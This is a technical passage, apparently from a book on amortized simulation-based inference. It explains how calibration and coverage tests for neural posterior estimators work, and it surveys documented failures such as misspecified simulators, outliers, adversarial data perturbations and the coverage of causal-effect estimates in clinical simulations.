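Simulation-based calibration checks whether the true parameter behaves like one more random draw from the learned posterior. For a single parameter, the test has these steps:

1. Draw a parameter θ* from the task distribution.
2. Simulate a dataset x with that parameter.
3. Run the network on x and draw 99 values from the posterior it returns.
4. Count the draws that are smaller than θ*. This count, from 0 to 99, is the rank of the true value.
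5. Repeat many times and plot a histogram of the ranks.

Drawing a parameter and then a dataset gives the same distribution of pairs as drawing a dataset and then a parameter from the exact posterior for that dataset. If the learned posterior is exact, the true value and the 99 draws are therefore 100 independent draws from one distribution. The true value is equally likely to have any rank among them, so the histogram is flat apart from random variation.

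Errors in the learned posterior produce other shapes. In the workshop example, the exact posterior after a reading x is N(x/2, 1/2), which has a standard deviation of 0.707. The table shows what happens when the learned posterior has the wrong width or centre.

| Learned posterior | Shape of histogram | Ranks in lowest tenth | Ranks in highest tenth | Coverage of 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
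| Exact | Flat | 10% | 10% | 95% |
| Half the correct standard deviation | U | 26% | 26% | 67% |
| Twice the correct standard deviation | Hump | 0.5% | 0.5% | Over 99.9% |
| Centre 0.5 too high | Slope | 28% | 2% | 89% |

When the posterior is too narrow, the true value often lies above or below nearly all the draws, so the ranks cluster at both ends. When it is too wide, the true value usually ranks near the middle. When it is centred too high, most draws lie above the true value, so the true value has a low rank.

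When a model has several parameters, the tester first has to reduce each set of values to a single number, called the test quantity. In the doctoral thesis *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference*, Delaunoy (2024) simulated a feather whose falling times depend on gravity and air resistance, and used the product of the gravitational constant and the drag coefficient as the test quantity. Delaunoy trained four kinds of network on the same 10,000 simulations and tested each on 1,000 more. Testing whether the histogram was flat gave a p-value of 0.00003 for the neural posterior estimator, about 0.009 for two other methods and 0.22 for a ratio estimator, which learns how much the data raise or lower the density of each parameter value.

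The posterior estimator was nevertheless more accurate on average than the ratio estimator. Its log density at the true parameters averaged 1.55, compared with 0.90 for the ratio estimator, which means its posteriors had a smaller average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the exact ones. A small p-value is evidence of some error but does not measure its size. Nearly every trained network has some error, so most would fail the test given enough simulations.

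### Expected coverage

The expected coverage test measures how often the learned posterior's credible regions contain the true value, θ*. For each simulated dataset, the tester finds the smallest region that holds 95% of the learned posterior and records whether θ* lies inside. The proportion of datasets where it does is an estimate of the average coverage. Testers usually repeat this for levels from 5% to 95% and plot the results against the stated levels. A curve below the diagonal indicates an overconfident network, and a curve above it indicates a conservative one.

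Delaunoy shows that testing the coverage of highest-density regions is a special case of simulation-based calibration, in which the test quantity is the learned posterior's density. The true value belongs to the 95% region if its density is higher than that of at least 5% of the posterior draws. The true value's rank by density among the draws, collected over many simulations, therefore gives the coverage at every level.

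If the true coverage is p, an estimate from n simulations has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). With p at 95% and 1,000 simulations, this is about 0.7 percentage points, so the estimate for a calibrated network would usually fall between 93.6% and 96.4%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many simulations. *BayesFlow 2* (2026), which describes a software package for amortized inference, shows how to run a set of default diagnostics with one or two lines of code. Its example uses only ten simulated datasets. At 95% coverage, the standard error would be about 7 percentage points, so a serious test would need many more.

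Running more simulations does not help detect errors that cancel out in the average. If a network's 95% intervals cover the truth 90% of the time on half the datasets and 100% of the time on the other half, their expected coverage is exactly 95%.

### A network that ignores the data

An extreme case is a network that ignores the gauge and returns N(0, 1), the task distribution, for every reading. The true θ also comes from N(0, 1), so every rank is equally likely and the histogram is expected to be flat. The 95% interval always runs from −1.96 to 1.96, and 95% of rods have a θ in that range, so the expected coverage is also correct. However, the interval never contains the true value for a rod with θ = 3.

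A simple way to detect such a network is to plot its estimates against the true parameters, as *Amortized Bayesian Workflow* (Li, Vehtari and colleagues, 2024) recommends. The points would fall on a horizontal line. The average log density at the true parameters would also reveal the problem, since it is −1.42 for the constant answer and −1.07 for the exact posterior. A tester who cannot calculate the exact posterior's value can still see that the network does no better than the prior.

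The test quantity can also depend on the data, as the log likelihood does. In the workshop, the true θ gives the reading a higher likelihood than a random draw from N(0, 1) about 70% of the time, so its average rank is 70% of the maximum instead of 50%. This test needs a likelihood, though, which many simulators lack.

Tests of Accuracy with Random Points, another variant of the calibration test, ranks parameter values by their distance from a reference point. Delaunoy reports a proof that a flat histogram implies an exact posterior in the limit of many simulations. This can only hold if the reference point is allowed to depend on the dataset. If the reference point is chosen independently of the reading, a network that always returns N(0, 1) still passes, because the true value and the draws have the same distribution of distances. If the reading itself is the reference point, the network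 fails, because for the gauge a smaller distance means a higher likelihood.

A tester can also train a classifier to distinguish datasets paired with their true parameters from datasets paired with draws from the learned posterior. If the two kinds of pair have the same distribution, no classifier can do better than chance. If the estimator returns the same posterior for every dataset, large readings go with large parameters only in the true pairs, so even a simple classifier should detect the difference. A local version of this test examines the classifier's output at one observed dataset. A weak classifier may miss a real error, and Li and colleagues warn that the results can depend heavily on the classifier's design, its calibration, and the number of simulations used to train it.

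A tester can also measure coverage separately for different kinds of dataset. For readings near 4, the exact posterior is about N(2, 1/2), and the interval from −1.96 to 1.96 contains the true value only about 48% of the time. But only about one simulated reading in 200 is above 4 or below −4, so measuring this accurately takes many simulations. A dataset with many rows and columns may have no close neighbours among the simulations. The tester then has to fit another model that predicts coverage from the dataset, and that model can also be wrong.

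Simulations with θ fixed at 3 would reveal the problem, because coverage would be 0%. However, even the exact posterior covers that value only 41% of the time, so low coverage at a fixed parameter value does not prove that training failed. The number of simulated datasets needed also grows quickly with the number of parameters. Testing ten values of each of five parameters means 100,000 combinations, or 100 million datasets at 1,000 per combination.

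Some local tests would not detect a network that returns the same posterior for every dataset. Posterior simulation-based calibration starts from the observed dataset, draws a parameter from its learned posterior, and simulates a second dataset from that parameter. It then ranks the parameter among draws from the posterior given both datasets. If the network always returns N(0, 1), the parameter and the later draws come from the same distribution, so the network passes the test. The test also requires new simulations for every observed dataset and a network trained on inputs twice the usual size.

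### The 2022 study of overconfidence

In 2022, Hermans, Delaunoy and colleagues published a large comparison of expected coverage, which is also part of Delaunoy's thesis. They argued that overconfidence does more harm in science than excessive caution. An interval that is too narrow may lead researchers to reject a correct theory, while one that is too wide only fails to rule out some wrong theories. Many standard accuracy measures treat these errors alike.

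The study used seven simulators, including models of an epidemic, a queue, predators and prey, colliding black holes and a stream of stars. It compared two groups of methods:

- Amortized methods, namely neural posterior estimation and neural ratio estimation.
- Methods that start again for each dataset. Three used neural networks and concentrated their simulations on parameters that seemed plausible for that dataset. The other two were forms of approximate Bayesian computation, which keeps parameters whose simulated data resemble the observed data.

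The experimenters trained five amortized networks at each training budget, from 1,024 to 131,072 simulations, and tested them on at least 5,000 new simulations. The other methods were too slow for that many tests, so the experimenters used 300 datasets. Evaluating an amortized method took about 200 processor-days on average, compared with about 2,800 for a method that starts again for each dataset.

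Every method was overconfident on at least one problem. Overconfidence tended to be worse with small simulation budgets. Methods that start again for each dataset were especially prone to it, although the sequential ones among them were designed for small budgets. A large budget did not guarantee adequate coverage. Averaging the posteriors of five networks gave higher coverage than a typical single network, probably because the average is wider where the networks disagree, but some of these ensembles were still overconfident.

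The findings show that such failures were common among the methods of the time, but they don't give a failure rate for scientific applications. The problems had at most three unknown parameters, and the tests on 300 datasets had standard errors of up to 2.9 percentage points. The study did not include score-based methods, which later became popular. Some newer sequential methods train a network that is valid for a small region around the observed data, which makes local coverage tests computationally feasible.

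### Training networks to be less confident

Delaunoy's main remedy, balancing, was first designed for ratio estimators. A ratio estimator is a classifier that sees a parameter and a dataset and returns the probability d that they belong together, as opposed to being a random pairing. If training uses equal numbers of both kinds of pair, the best possible classifier satisfies

d/(1 − d) = posterior density/prior density.

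For a reading of 2 and θ = 1, the best classifier returns about 0.70, so the ratio is 2.33. Multiplying this by the prior density of 0.242 gives the posterior density, 0.564.

A classifier is balanced if its average output on matching pairs and its average output on random pairs add up to 1. Balanced training adds a penalty to the loss equal to λ times the squared difference between this sum and 1. The best possible classifier is balanced, so the penalty doesn't change which classifier is optimal. Delaunoy proves that balanced classifiers are, in a certain average sense, no more confident than the best one. The result doesn't guarantee coverage, because it holds only on average and doesn't concern credible regions.

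With λ set to 100, the balanced ratio estimator was conservative, on average over five runs, on all six test problems and at every budget from 1,024 to 131,072 simulations. The ordinary version was often overconfident, especially at small budgets. Balancing lowered the average log density at the true parameters when there were few simulations, but the difference shrank as the budget grew.

Too large a penalty can produce a network that ignores the data. A classifier that returns 0.5 for every pair is perfectly balanced, and it makes the posterior equal to the prior. On a particle-physics problem with 1,024 simulations, the estimator changed from overconfident to conservative at a λ of about 25 and began to return the prior at a λ of about 1,000. Choosing λ by coverage alone could therefore produce a useless estimator. Delaunoy recommends starting with a small λ and increasing it until the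 estimator becomes conservative.

In later work, Delaunoy and co-authors extended balancing to neural posterior estimators and another type of ratio estimator. Balancing made these estimators conservative on most of five test problems. The exception was Two Moons, whose posterior has two separate crescents. Every method remained overconfident there. The balance condition was also hard to satisfy for posterior estimators trained on few simulations, though starting training from a network that approximately returns the prior reduced the imbalance.

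The thesis proposes another remedy, Bayesian neural networks, which average over many plausible sets of weights. They reduced overconfidence even when the simulator needed too much computation to produce a large training set. Delaunoy observes that in most applied papers that report overconfidence, the algorithm stays the same.

### Conformal calibration

A tester can also correct the regions after training. Delaunoy describes a simple version, which replaces the 95% region with the region whose stated level achieved 95% coverage in the tests. Conformal calibration adds a coverage guarantee that holds for a finite number of simulations.

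It needs a score that measures how badly a parameter value fits the network's output. For the network with half the correct standard deviation, a natural score is the distance between θ and x/2, divided by the network's standard deviation of 0.354. The method then works as follows:

1. Simulate 999 new parameters and datasets that played no part in training.
2. Calculate the score of each true parameter.
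3. Find the 950th smallest score.
4. For a new dataset, report every value of θ with a score no larger than this.

If the new problem comes from the same distribution as the 999 calibration problems, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined order. It therefore has at least a 95% chance of being among the lowest 950, regardless of the network's accuracy. In the example, the 950th score would be about 3.92 instead of 1.96, and the corrected interval would be x/2 ± 1.39, which is the exact credible interval.

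The guarantee is still about average coverage. For the network that always returns N(0, 1), the natural score is the distance of θ from zero, and the 950th smallest score would be about 1.96. So calibration leaves the interval unchanged, and the interval still never covers θ = 3.

### Confidence sets from test inversion

To get a guarantee for each fixed parameter, a statistician can test every candidate value and keep those the test does not reject. This procedure is called test inversion, or a Neyman construction. The learned estimator supplies the test statistic, and simulations determine how large the statistic must be to reject a value.

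Suppose the statistic is the distance between a candidate θ and the network's estimate, x/2. When the true value is 0, the estimate varies around 0, and 95% of the distances are below 0.98. When the true value is 3, the estimate varies around 1.5, and 95% of the distances are below 2.32. The limit is therefore larger at 3, which compensates for the estimate's bias towards zero. For a reading of 2, the estimate is 1, and the values that survive run from about 0.02 to 3.64. Sets built in this way contain the true value in 95% of repeated measurements, whatever it is. (Kim and Zhai's possibility contour gives the p-value of a test of this kind.)

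The two methods differ in what they guarantee and assume.

| | Conformal calibration | Test inversion |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantee | At least 95% coverage averaged over the task distribution | At least 95% coverage at each fixed parameter |
| Main assumption | New problems come from the same distribution as the calibration problems | The simulator is correct at the true parameter, and the rejection limits are accurate |
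| Simulations | One calibration set | Enough to find the limit at every candidate value |
| Result for a network that ignores the data | −1.96 to 1.96 every time | Every possible value of θ |

The last row shows why the stronger guarantee can be more useful. If the network's output never changes, the statistic contains no information about the reading. The test then cannot reject any value, so the resulting set is useless but still contains the true value.

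Testing every candidate value becomes difficult as the number of parameters grows. With 1,000 simulations at each candidate and 100 values per parameter, one parameter requires 100,000 simulations and two require 10 million. A regression can estimate how the rejection limit changes with the parameter, but coverage then depends on the regression's accuracy. Delaunoy points to methods by Dalmasso and colleagues that use classifiers to construct such sets and also check coverage across the parameter space.

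### Checking each dataset and falling back on slower methods

A network that performs well on average can still be unreliable on a particular dataset. Li and colleagues propose a workflow that checks each dataset and uses a slower method when a check fails. They first test the trained network with simulation-based calibration and a plot of estimates against true parameters. If the network passes, each real dataset goes through up to three steps.

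The first step measures how unusual the dataset is. It reduces the dataset to a few summary numbers and calculates their distance from the average summaries of the training data, allowing for spread and correlation. If the distance is below the 95th percentile of the training distances, the workflow accepts the network's posterior.

Otherwise, the second step reweights draws from the network's posterior. The weight of a draw θ is

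likelihood of θ × prior density of θ / learned posterior density of θ.

If the network returned N(0, 1) for a reading of 2, the prior and learned densities would cancel. A draw at 1 would then get about 55 times the weight of a draw at −1, because it makes the reading about 55 times as likely. The method works poorly when a few very large weights dominate the result. The workflow therefore estimates Pareto k̂, a measure of how heavy the upper tail of the weights is, and accepts the result only if k̂ is at most 0.7.

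If that check fails too, the third step runs Markov chain Monte Carlo, starting from the network's draws. The workflow accepts the result if many parallel chains agree closely enough.

Li and colleagues tried this on four problems. For the first, a model of extreme values, they simulated test data from a prior twice as wide as the training prior. The others were a simulated regression with yes-or-no outcomes, experiments on perception in mice, and a decision model applied to 15,000 people.

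| Problem | Datasets | Accepted from network | Accepted after reweighting | Accepted after sampling | Unresolved | Minutes, workflow | Minutes, sampling only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme values | 1,000 | 523 | 357 | 87 | 33 | 15 | 85 |
| Regression | 10,000 | 9,519 | 425 | 56 | 0 | 5 | 688 |
| Mouse perception | 8,526 | 7,213 | 1,215 | 69 | 29 | 37 | 2,217 |
| Human decisions | 15,000 | 13,498 | 827 | 554 | 121 | 659 | 11,594 |

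Altogether the workflow took about half a day, compared with an estimated ten days for sampling alone. The times include training the networks.

The first check is the least reliable because it tests only the data, not the posterior. It flagged about 5% of the regression datasets, as its threshold implies, although they came from the training distribution and the network's posteriors for them were good. It also accepted some datasets for which the posterior was poor. A network that ignored the data would pass this check on most datasets, so the tests after training are needed to rule out such a network. Li and colleagues suggest sending every dataset to the second step when accuracy matters more than speed.

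The second and third steps need a likelihood, so this protection is unavailable for many simulators. The workflow saves time mainly when there are many datasets to analyse.

### Whether testing can replace understanding

Some people argue that a thoroughly tested estimator doesn't need an explanation. This is a form of what philosophers of science call computational reliabilism, the view that a procedure's record of success can justify trusting its results even if nobody can follow its steps. The argument suits learned estimators well because a tester can check one on thousands of problems with known answers, and its weights don't change between testing and use. Understanding a procedure also doesn't guarantee good coverage. The rule for the workshop's exact credible interval is easy to follow, yet the interval misses a θ of 3 more than half the time.

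The main objection to these tests is that they cover only simulated conditions. In *Neural Simulation-based Inference with Hierarchical Priors for Detached Eclipsing Binaries*, Hough and Bloom (2026) trained a network to infer 16 properties of pairs of stars that periodically block each other's light. They report accurate estimates and well-calibrated uncertainties on nearly 5,000 new simulations. But both the training and test simulations took the stars' sizes, temperatures and luminosities from the same family of stellar models, give or take 5%. Hough and Bloom acknowledge that using a different family might shift several properties together, and leave measuring this to future work. Adding more simulations of the same kind would make the coverage estimate more precise but would not test the stellar models. If those models are wrong, the network can fail on real data even after passing every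 simulated test.

Testing on simulated data can miss rare failures even when the simulator is correct. If a network fails badly on one dataset in 10,000, a test with 1,000 datasets has about a 90% chance of containing no such case.

One reply is to test the estimator under a wider range of conditions, as Li and colleagues did with the extreme-value model. Hough and Bloom could similarly simulate stars from another family of models and run their network on them. This answers the objection only for alternatives that someone has thought of and can simulate. A check for unusual data can detect some of the others, but only those that change the summaries used in the check.

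Real cases with independently known answers provide a stronger test. Astronomers have precisely measured the masses and radii of nearly 400 of these star pairs. According to Hough and Bloom, Windemuth and colleagues compared the results of an earlier, non-neural method with such measurements in 2019. The results agreed well for clearly separated, ordinary stars but were less accurate for red giants, partly because of the stellar models, in Windemuth and colleagues' view. Simulations based on those models could not have revealed this problem. However, many fields have few such reference cases, and the best-studied objects may not be typical of the rest.

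Classical guarantees also depend on a correct model, but a formula lets a statistician work out what happens when the model is wrong. Anyone can use the least-squares formula to calculate how far one faulty outcome will move the slope in any dataset, without simulating the fault. The same calculation for a learned estimator would require knowing how the network combines the observations. The partial accounts of TabPFN don't yet provide this, and they too rest on finite sets of experiments.

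Testing can therefore justify using a network without a full explanation of how it works when the simulator is credible and average performance is what matters, as in a survey of thousands of stars. It offers much less support for a single unusual result or for data from a process that nobody simulated. Even a partial understanding of the network helps in those cases, because it suggests what to test. For example, someone who knows that attention averages over rows can test datasets with copied rows instead of waiting for them to turn up at random.

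## Documented failures and their causes

A trained network returns an answer for any input of the right shape. The workshop network halves the reading whether the gauge works, sticks or reports in the wrong unit, and its output doesn't show which of these happened. Some documented failures come from this kind of mismatch between the data and the training simulations. Others come from deliberate tampering with the data, and some occur even when the assumptions behind the analysis hold.

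### Data outside the task distribution

Peyrard and Cho tested their mutual-information networks on datasets built from distributions and transformations absent from training. The table gives the mean squared errors on familiar and unfamiliar datasets.

| Estimator | Familiar, 10–100 rows | Unfamiliar, 10–100 rows | Familiar, 100–200 rows | Unfamiliar, 100–200 rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain transformer | 0.0046 | 0.015 | 0.0025 | 0.0077 |
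| Set Transformer | 0.0062 | 0.013 | 0.0024 | 0.0085 |
| KSG | 0.029 | 0.012 | 0.0078 | 0.0072 |

The plain transformer's error roughly tripled on unfamiliar datasets at both sample sizes, and its lead over KSG disappeared. KSG's error fell, so these datasets were easier for it, at least in small samples. The paper describes the networks as better than the baselines at all sample sizes, but on unfamiliar data their differences from KSG are well within the margins of error. The networks still did far better than neural competitors such as MINE.

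According to Peyrard and Cho, most of the loss of accuracy on unfamiliar data in the descriptive tasks came from the networks' difficulty with large inputs. A user who converts a column from metres to millimetres multiplies every value by 1,000, which could be enough to make the answer inaccurate. For a standard deviation, the user can easily guard against this by dividing the data by a rough measure of their spread and multiplying the network's answer by the same number. There is no such simple fix for data whose distribution has an unfamiliar shape. The standard-deviation network generalized poorly to log-normal data, which have a long right tail.

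Networks can also learn accidental features of the task distribution. If the non-normal datasets in training usually contained larger values than the normal ones, a normality classifier could get many labels right by checking the size of the values. Peyrard and Cho think standardizing the datasets would prevent such shortcuts, although it would make training harder. In all these tests the network returns a single number or a probability, with no sign that the input is unfamiliar.

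In *Neural Architectures for Amortized Bayesian Inference*, Shreshtth, Hazra and Mukherjee (2026) found that changes in the noise did little harm to the networks' estimates. They trained a Deep Sets network and a Set Transformer to estimate the 20 coefficients of a linear regression, then tested them on 600 new tasks for each kind of noise. The table gives squared errors summed over the coefficients.

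| Noise | Deep Sets error | Coverage of 95% intervals | Set Transformer error | Coverage of 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 6.86 | 98.0% | 1.72 | 98.4% |
| Normal, standard deviation 3 | 7.17 | 97.4% | 1.56 | 99.1% |
| Strongly skewed to the left | 8.00 | 97.4% | 1.73 | 98.6% |
| Two unequal peaks, the smaller at 4 | 9.99 | 95.3% | 3.36 | 95.5% |

This is weak evidence of robustness to a changed signal-to-noise ratio, because the noise was small relative to the signal throughout the test. The coefficients had a standard deviation of 9, so the signal had a variance of 20 × 81 = 1,620. Tripling the standard deviation of the noise lowered the ratio of signal variance to noise variance from 1,620 to 180. Shreshtth and colleagues also mention slow and unstable training under heavy-tailed and multimodal noise, so the networks may have been trained on some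 of these noise types before the test.

### A simulator that is wrong

Data can look ordinary even when the simulator describes them wrongly. Suppose the workshop's gauge has worn, so that its error has a variance of 4 instead of 1. The network still returns N(x/2, 1/2), and its 95% intervals now contain the true value for only about 78% of rods. Yet 93% of the readings lie between −4 and 4, the range that contained nearly all the training readings. A single reading therefore rarely reveals the problem, but a hundred readings would, because their variance would be about 5 instead of 2.

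O'Callaghan, Mandel and Gilmore (2025), in *Robust Amortized Simulation-Based Inference via Learned Error Models*, measured such failures in four tasks and proposed a remedy. Their calibration score summarizes the gap between actual and stated coverage over all levels. It is 0 for a calibrated network and positive for one whose regions contain the truth more often than stated. It would be −0.5 if the regions never contained the truth.

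| Task | How the real data differ from the simulations | Standard network | Fixed noise added in training | Learned error model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour growth | Cells are missing from tumour cores | −0.44 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Epidemic | 5% of weekend infections are recorded on Mondays | −0.45 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Pendulum | Measurement noise is 20%, not 5% | −0.45 | −0.21 | 0.19 |
| Stellar spectra | The stars come from an unusual, metal-poor group | −0.29 | −0.49 | 0.01 |

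In the pendulum task, the standard network's point estimates remained good and were better than the remedy's (a standardized error of 0.06, compared with 0.09), but its uncertainty estimates were poorly calibrated. If the noise is four times as large as the network assumes, the errors in the two estimated parameters are too, but the reported regions stay the same size. With normally distributed errors, a 95% region would then contain the true values only 17% of the time, and the calibration score would be −0.44, almost exactly the observed value.

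The epidemic result is more surprising because the data changed so little. The network receives six summaries of the outbreak, including its autocorrelation. The simulator has no weekly reporting cycle, so even a faint one in the data may push a summary outside the range seen in training. A check for unusual summaries, like the one in Li and colleagues' workflow, might catch this, but the user has to run it separately.

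The remedy adds an error model between the simulator and the real data. It has three stages:

1. Train one network to approximate the simulator's likelihood and another to approximate the posterior.
2. Assume that real observations equal simulated ones plus normally distributed noise, and fit the size and correlations of this noise to a collection of real observations, together with the posterior network. The true parameters of these observations can be unknown.
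3. Fix the learned noise, add it to new simulations, and train the posterior network further on them.

The version in the table lets the amount of noise vary with the parameters. A simpler version with constant noise scored between −0.04 and 0.16. Noise chosen in advance worked about as well on the tumour and epidemic tasks but badly on the other two, where it did not resemble the real discrepancy.

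When the simulator is right, the method's regions are slightly too wide, because it is difficult to train the learned noise down to zero. In the workshop, a leftover noise variance of 0.2 would change the network's answer from N(x/2, 1/2) to N(x/2.2, 0.545). The intervals would be about 4% wider than the exact ones and cover the truth about 96% of the time. This small loss of precision is worth accepting for protection against a score of −0.45. The larger practical drawbacks are the longer training and the need for real data. O'Callaghan and colleagues used 10,000 real observations. The method was stable with more than 100 but had poor coverage with very few.

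Real observations cannot reveal the source of a discrepancy when their true parameters are unknown. If the workshop measures many rods once each and finds a variance of 5, the gauge's error variance may have risen to 4, or the variance of the rods themselves may have. For a rod that reads 5, the best estimate is 1 in the first case and 4 in the second. Using the learned error model means assuming that the discrepancy is noise. O'Callaghan and colleagues acknowledge that some such assumption is unavoidable, and that their method can remain biased if the chosen error model cannot represent the real discrepancy.

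### Outliers and training on contaminated data

A few wrong records can do as much damage as a wrong simulator. If one of ten gauge readings is wrongly recorded as 100, the exact posterior mean for that rod moves by about 9, while the 95% interval extends only 0.6 on either side. The failure is in the target rule, so a perfectly trained network would share it. *Amortised and provably-robust simulation-based inference* (2026) proves that, under mild conditions, a contaminated observation can have unlimited influence on the posterior when a network learns the likelihood. The paper replaces the likelihood with a different loss and proves robustness results for the new method.

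Simulating the contamination changes the target rule, so nobody has to write a separate rule for rejecting outliers. Suppose the training program replaces 5% of gauge readings with values from N(0, 100) that are unrelated to the rod. After a reading of 2, the posterior mean is 0.98, compared with 1 before. After a reading of 10, it is practically 0 instead of 5, because such a reading is almost certainly faulty, and the interval returns to the prior's −1.96 to 1.96.

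*Testing and Improving the Robustness of Amortized Bayesian Inference for Cognitive Models* (2024) reports how far estimates for the diffusion decision model moved when the experimenters inserted contaminated response times between 0.01 and 25 seconds. Networks trained on clean data were highly sensitive to the contaminants, and including contaminants in training made them more robust. *ForwardFlow* (2026) argues more generally that if some function can correct the bias from a known kind of contamination, a network trained on contaminated simulations can approximate that function. The argument covers missing data as well as outliers.

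A small clinical trial can borrow data from an earlier one, but this gives misleading results if the outcomes have changed since. Huang, Lee and He (2026), in *Amortized Data Borrowing with Exchangeability-Aware Neural Posterior Estimation*, trained a network on simulated pairs of studies that differed in their patients, their outcomes or both. In the harder cases of changed outcomes, the network's bias was up to five times smaller than that of the best classical method, and its false positive rate stayed close to the intended level. But Huang and colleagues stress that the approximation is valid only for the kinds of mismatch that the training simulator covers.

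In *Minimum Distance Summaries for Robust Neural Posterior Estimation*, Khoo, Prangle and colleagues (2026) change the network's input without changing the trained network. They look for summary values that would predict data close to the observed dataset, and give the network those values instead of the observed summaries. They measure closeness with the maximum mean discrepancy, so a few extreme points have little influence. They report substantial gains in robustness with little extra computation. Because the correction is separate from the network, a user could add it to an estimator someone else trained.

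### Small hostile changes to the data

Accidental errors are seldom the worst possible ones. Gloeckler, Deistler and Macke (2023), in *Adversarial robustness of amortized Bayesian inference*, searched for the worst ones deliberately. Given an observation x and a trained network q, they looked for the small change δ that moves the reported posterior furthest:

maximize KL( q(θ | x) ‖ q(θ | x + δ) ), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

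The search follows the gradient of the divergence with respect to the data, so the attacker needs access to the network. The experiments used networks trained on 100,000 simulations per task and attacked 10,000 new observations, with the maximum size ε of the changes to the data set between 0.1 and 2.0. Random changes of the same size served as a comparison.

The adversarial changes were hardly visible in plots of the data. But on every benchmark task except a linear one with normal noise, they shifted the posterior several orders of magnitude further than random changes did, as measured by the divergence. Stronger attacks produced narrow posteriors around the wrong parameters, and a user would see no warning.

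Even the exact posterior should change somewhat when the data change. In the workshop, changing the reading by δ produces a divergence of δ²/4 between the old and new exact posteriors, which is 0.0025 for a δ of 0.1 and 1 for a δ of 2. To find out whether the networks were at fault, Gloeckler and colleagues compared attacks on different networks trained for the same task. The attacks differed considerably, so they depended mostly on weaknesses of the particular network. On some tasks, they also calculated the posterior for the altered data with a slower method and confirmed that the network's answer was wrong.

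Simulating new data from the reported posterior can expose such an attack. In one example, the neuron fired once in the recording but twice in simulations from the attacked posterior. An analyst can use this check only if they have the simulator and think to run the comparison.

Their defence penalizes networks whose posterior changes quickly with the data. The penalty is β times the Fisher information of the reported posterior with respect to the data, summed over the data's dimensions. For a workshop network that returns N(wx, s²), this information is w²/s². Adding β times this to the average log loss and minimizing gives

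w = 1/(2(1 + β)) and s² = 1 − w.

With β = 0, the network returns the exact posterior. With β = 0.5, it returns N(x/3, 2/3), and a given change in the reading produces only a third as much divergence between posteriors as it does at β = 0. The drawbacks are a wider interval, which covers the truth about 97% of the time on clean data, and estimates closer to the prior mean.

The experiments showed the same trade-off. The defence made the networks much more robust and usually underconfident. At intermediate values of β, they lost only a modest amount of accuracy. The defence made training take about four times as long. Averaging several networks or adding random noise in training barely helped. The defence also worked on a model of a crab's nerve circuit with 31 parameters.

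Later work has sought guarantees against corrupted data in general. *Robust Simulation Based Inference Through Robust Optimal Transport* (2026) distinguishes an adversary who can replace a small fraction of the data from one who can shift every point slightly. It measures the first kind of corruption by total variation distance and the second by Wasserstein distance, the average distance the data have to move. The 2023 attacks resemble the second kind but are also tailored to one network's weights. A robust summary of the data helps against them only if the network's response to that summary is also smooth.

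### Failures on the network's own task distribution

A network's uncertainty estimates can be wrong even when new data come from the same process as its training data. In another experiment, Shreshtth and colleagues generated each regression task from one of 5, 10 or 50 fixed coefficient vectors. Each task had 20 predictors and 10 to 30 observations.

| Vectors on the list | Ridge error | Deep Sets error | Deep Sets coverage | Set Transformer error | Set Transformer coverage |
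|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.03 | 0.25 | 98.0% | 0.04 | 99.9% |
| 10 | 5.25 | 1.03 | 92.8% | 0.10 | 98.0% |
| 50 | 4.82 | 6.24 | 31.5% | 2.37 | 62.3% |

With 50 vectors, the nominal 95% intervals of the two networks covered the truth 31.5% and 62.3% of the time, and Deep Sets was less accurate than ridge regression. The problem had not become much harder. The average squared distance between two of the vectors is about 360, so even ten observations with a noise variance of 1 are almost always enough to identify the vector that generated the data. The target rule's error is therefore close to zero, so nearly all of the networks' error is an amortization gap.

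Someone who receives only the finished network cannot detect this from its output, but a standard coverage test on new simulations would reveal it.

### A clinical simulation that satisfies the causal assumptions

Users of TabPFN or CausalPFN cannot easily run such a test for their own field, because other people chose the task distribution. In *Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Causal Inference*, Mourao, Hajage and colleagues (2026) built two simulators from real clinical data to see how well these networks estimate average treatment effects.

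The Indomethacin scenario is based on data from 570 patients who had an endoscopic procedure. The treatment is an incision called a sphincterotomy, the outcome is inflammation of the pancreas, and there are four confounders. The Rotterdam scenario is based on data from 2,260 patients with breast cancer. The treatment is chemotherapy, the outcome is death or recurrence within five years, and there are eight confounders. All variables are binary. The program simulates each patient by drawing a combination of confounder values at its observed frequency, then a treatment at the frequency observed for that combination, then an outcome at the frequency observed for that combination and treatment.

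The causal assumptions therefore hold by construction. The estimators receive every confounder, and no combination of confounder values guarantees or rules out treatment. The true effect has a magnitude of 6.2 percentage points in the Indomethacin scenario and 10.1 in the Rotterdam scenario. Confounding is strong, since the raw difference between treated and untreated patients differs from the true effect by about 6.0 and 10.5 points, respectively.

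Mourao and colleagues simulated 1,000 datasets of each size and compared three ways of using a prediction method. G-computation is the plug-in estimate from the earlier hospital example. The two-model version trains or prompts the predictor separately on treated and untreated patients. Inverse probability weighting predicts the treatment rather than the outcome, weights each patient by one over the predicted probability of the treatment they received, and compares the weighted observed outcomes. CausalPFN takes the table and returns an effect with a credible interval, without any of these procedures. The other methods got their intervals from 599 bootstrap resamples.

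The table shows the coverage of the 95% intervals, in percent, for samples of 200, 500 and 1,000 patients.

| Method | Indomethacin, 200 | 500 | 1,000 | Rotterdam, 200 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CausalPFN | 76.3 | 67.4 | 54.3 | 67.1 | 69.7 | 67.6 |
| TabPFN, g-computation | 83.9 | 85.7 | 88.1 | 75.4 | 83.6 | 86.4 |
| TabPFN, two-model g-computation | 91.7 | 91.7 | 93.7 | 89.1 | 91.6 | 91.5 |
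| TabPFN, weighting | 94.3 | 94.7 | 95.2 | 91.4 | 92.5 | 91.1 |
| Logistic regression, g-computation | 94.5 | 94.7 | 94.5 | 93.5 | 95.2 | 95.4 |
| Logistic regression, weighting | 94.9 | 94.6 | 94.7 | 92.0 | 86.1 | 75.1 |

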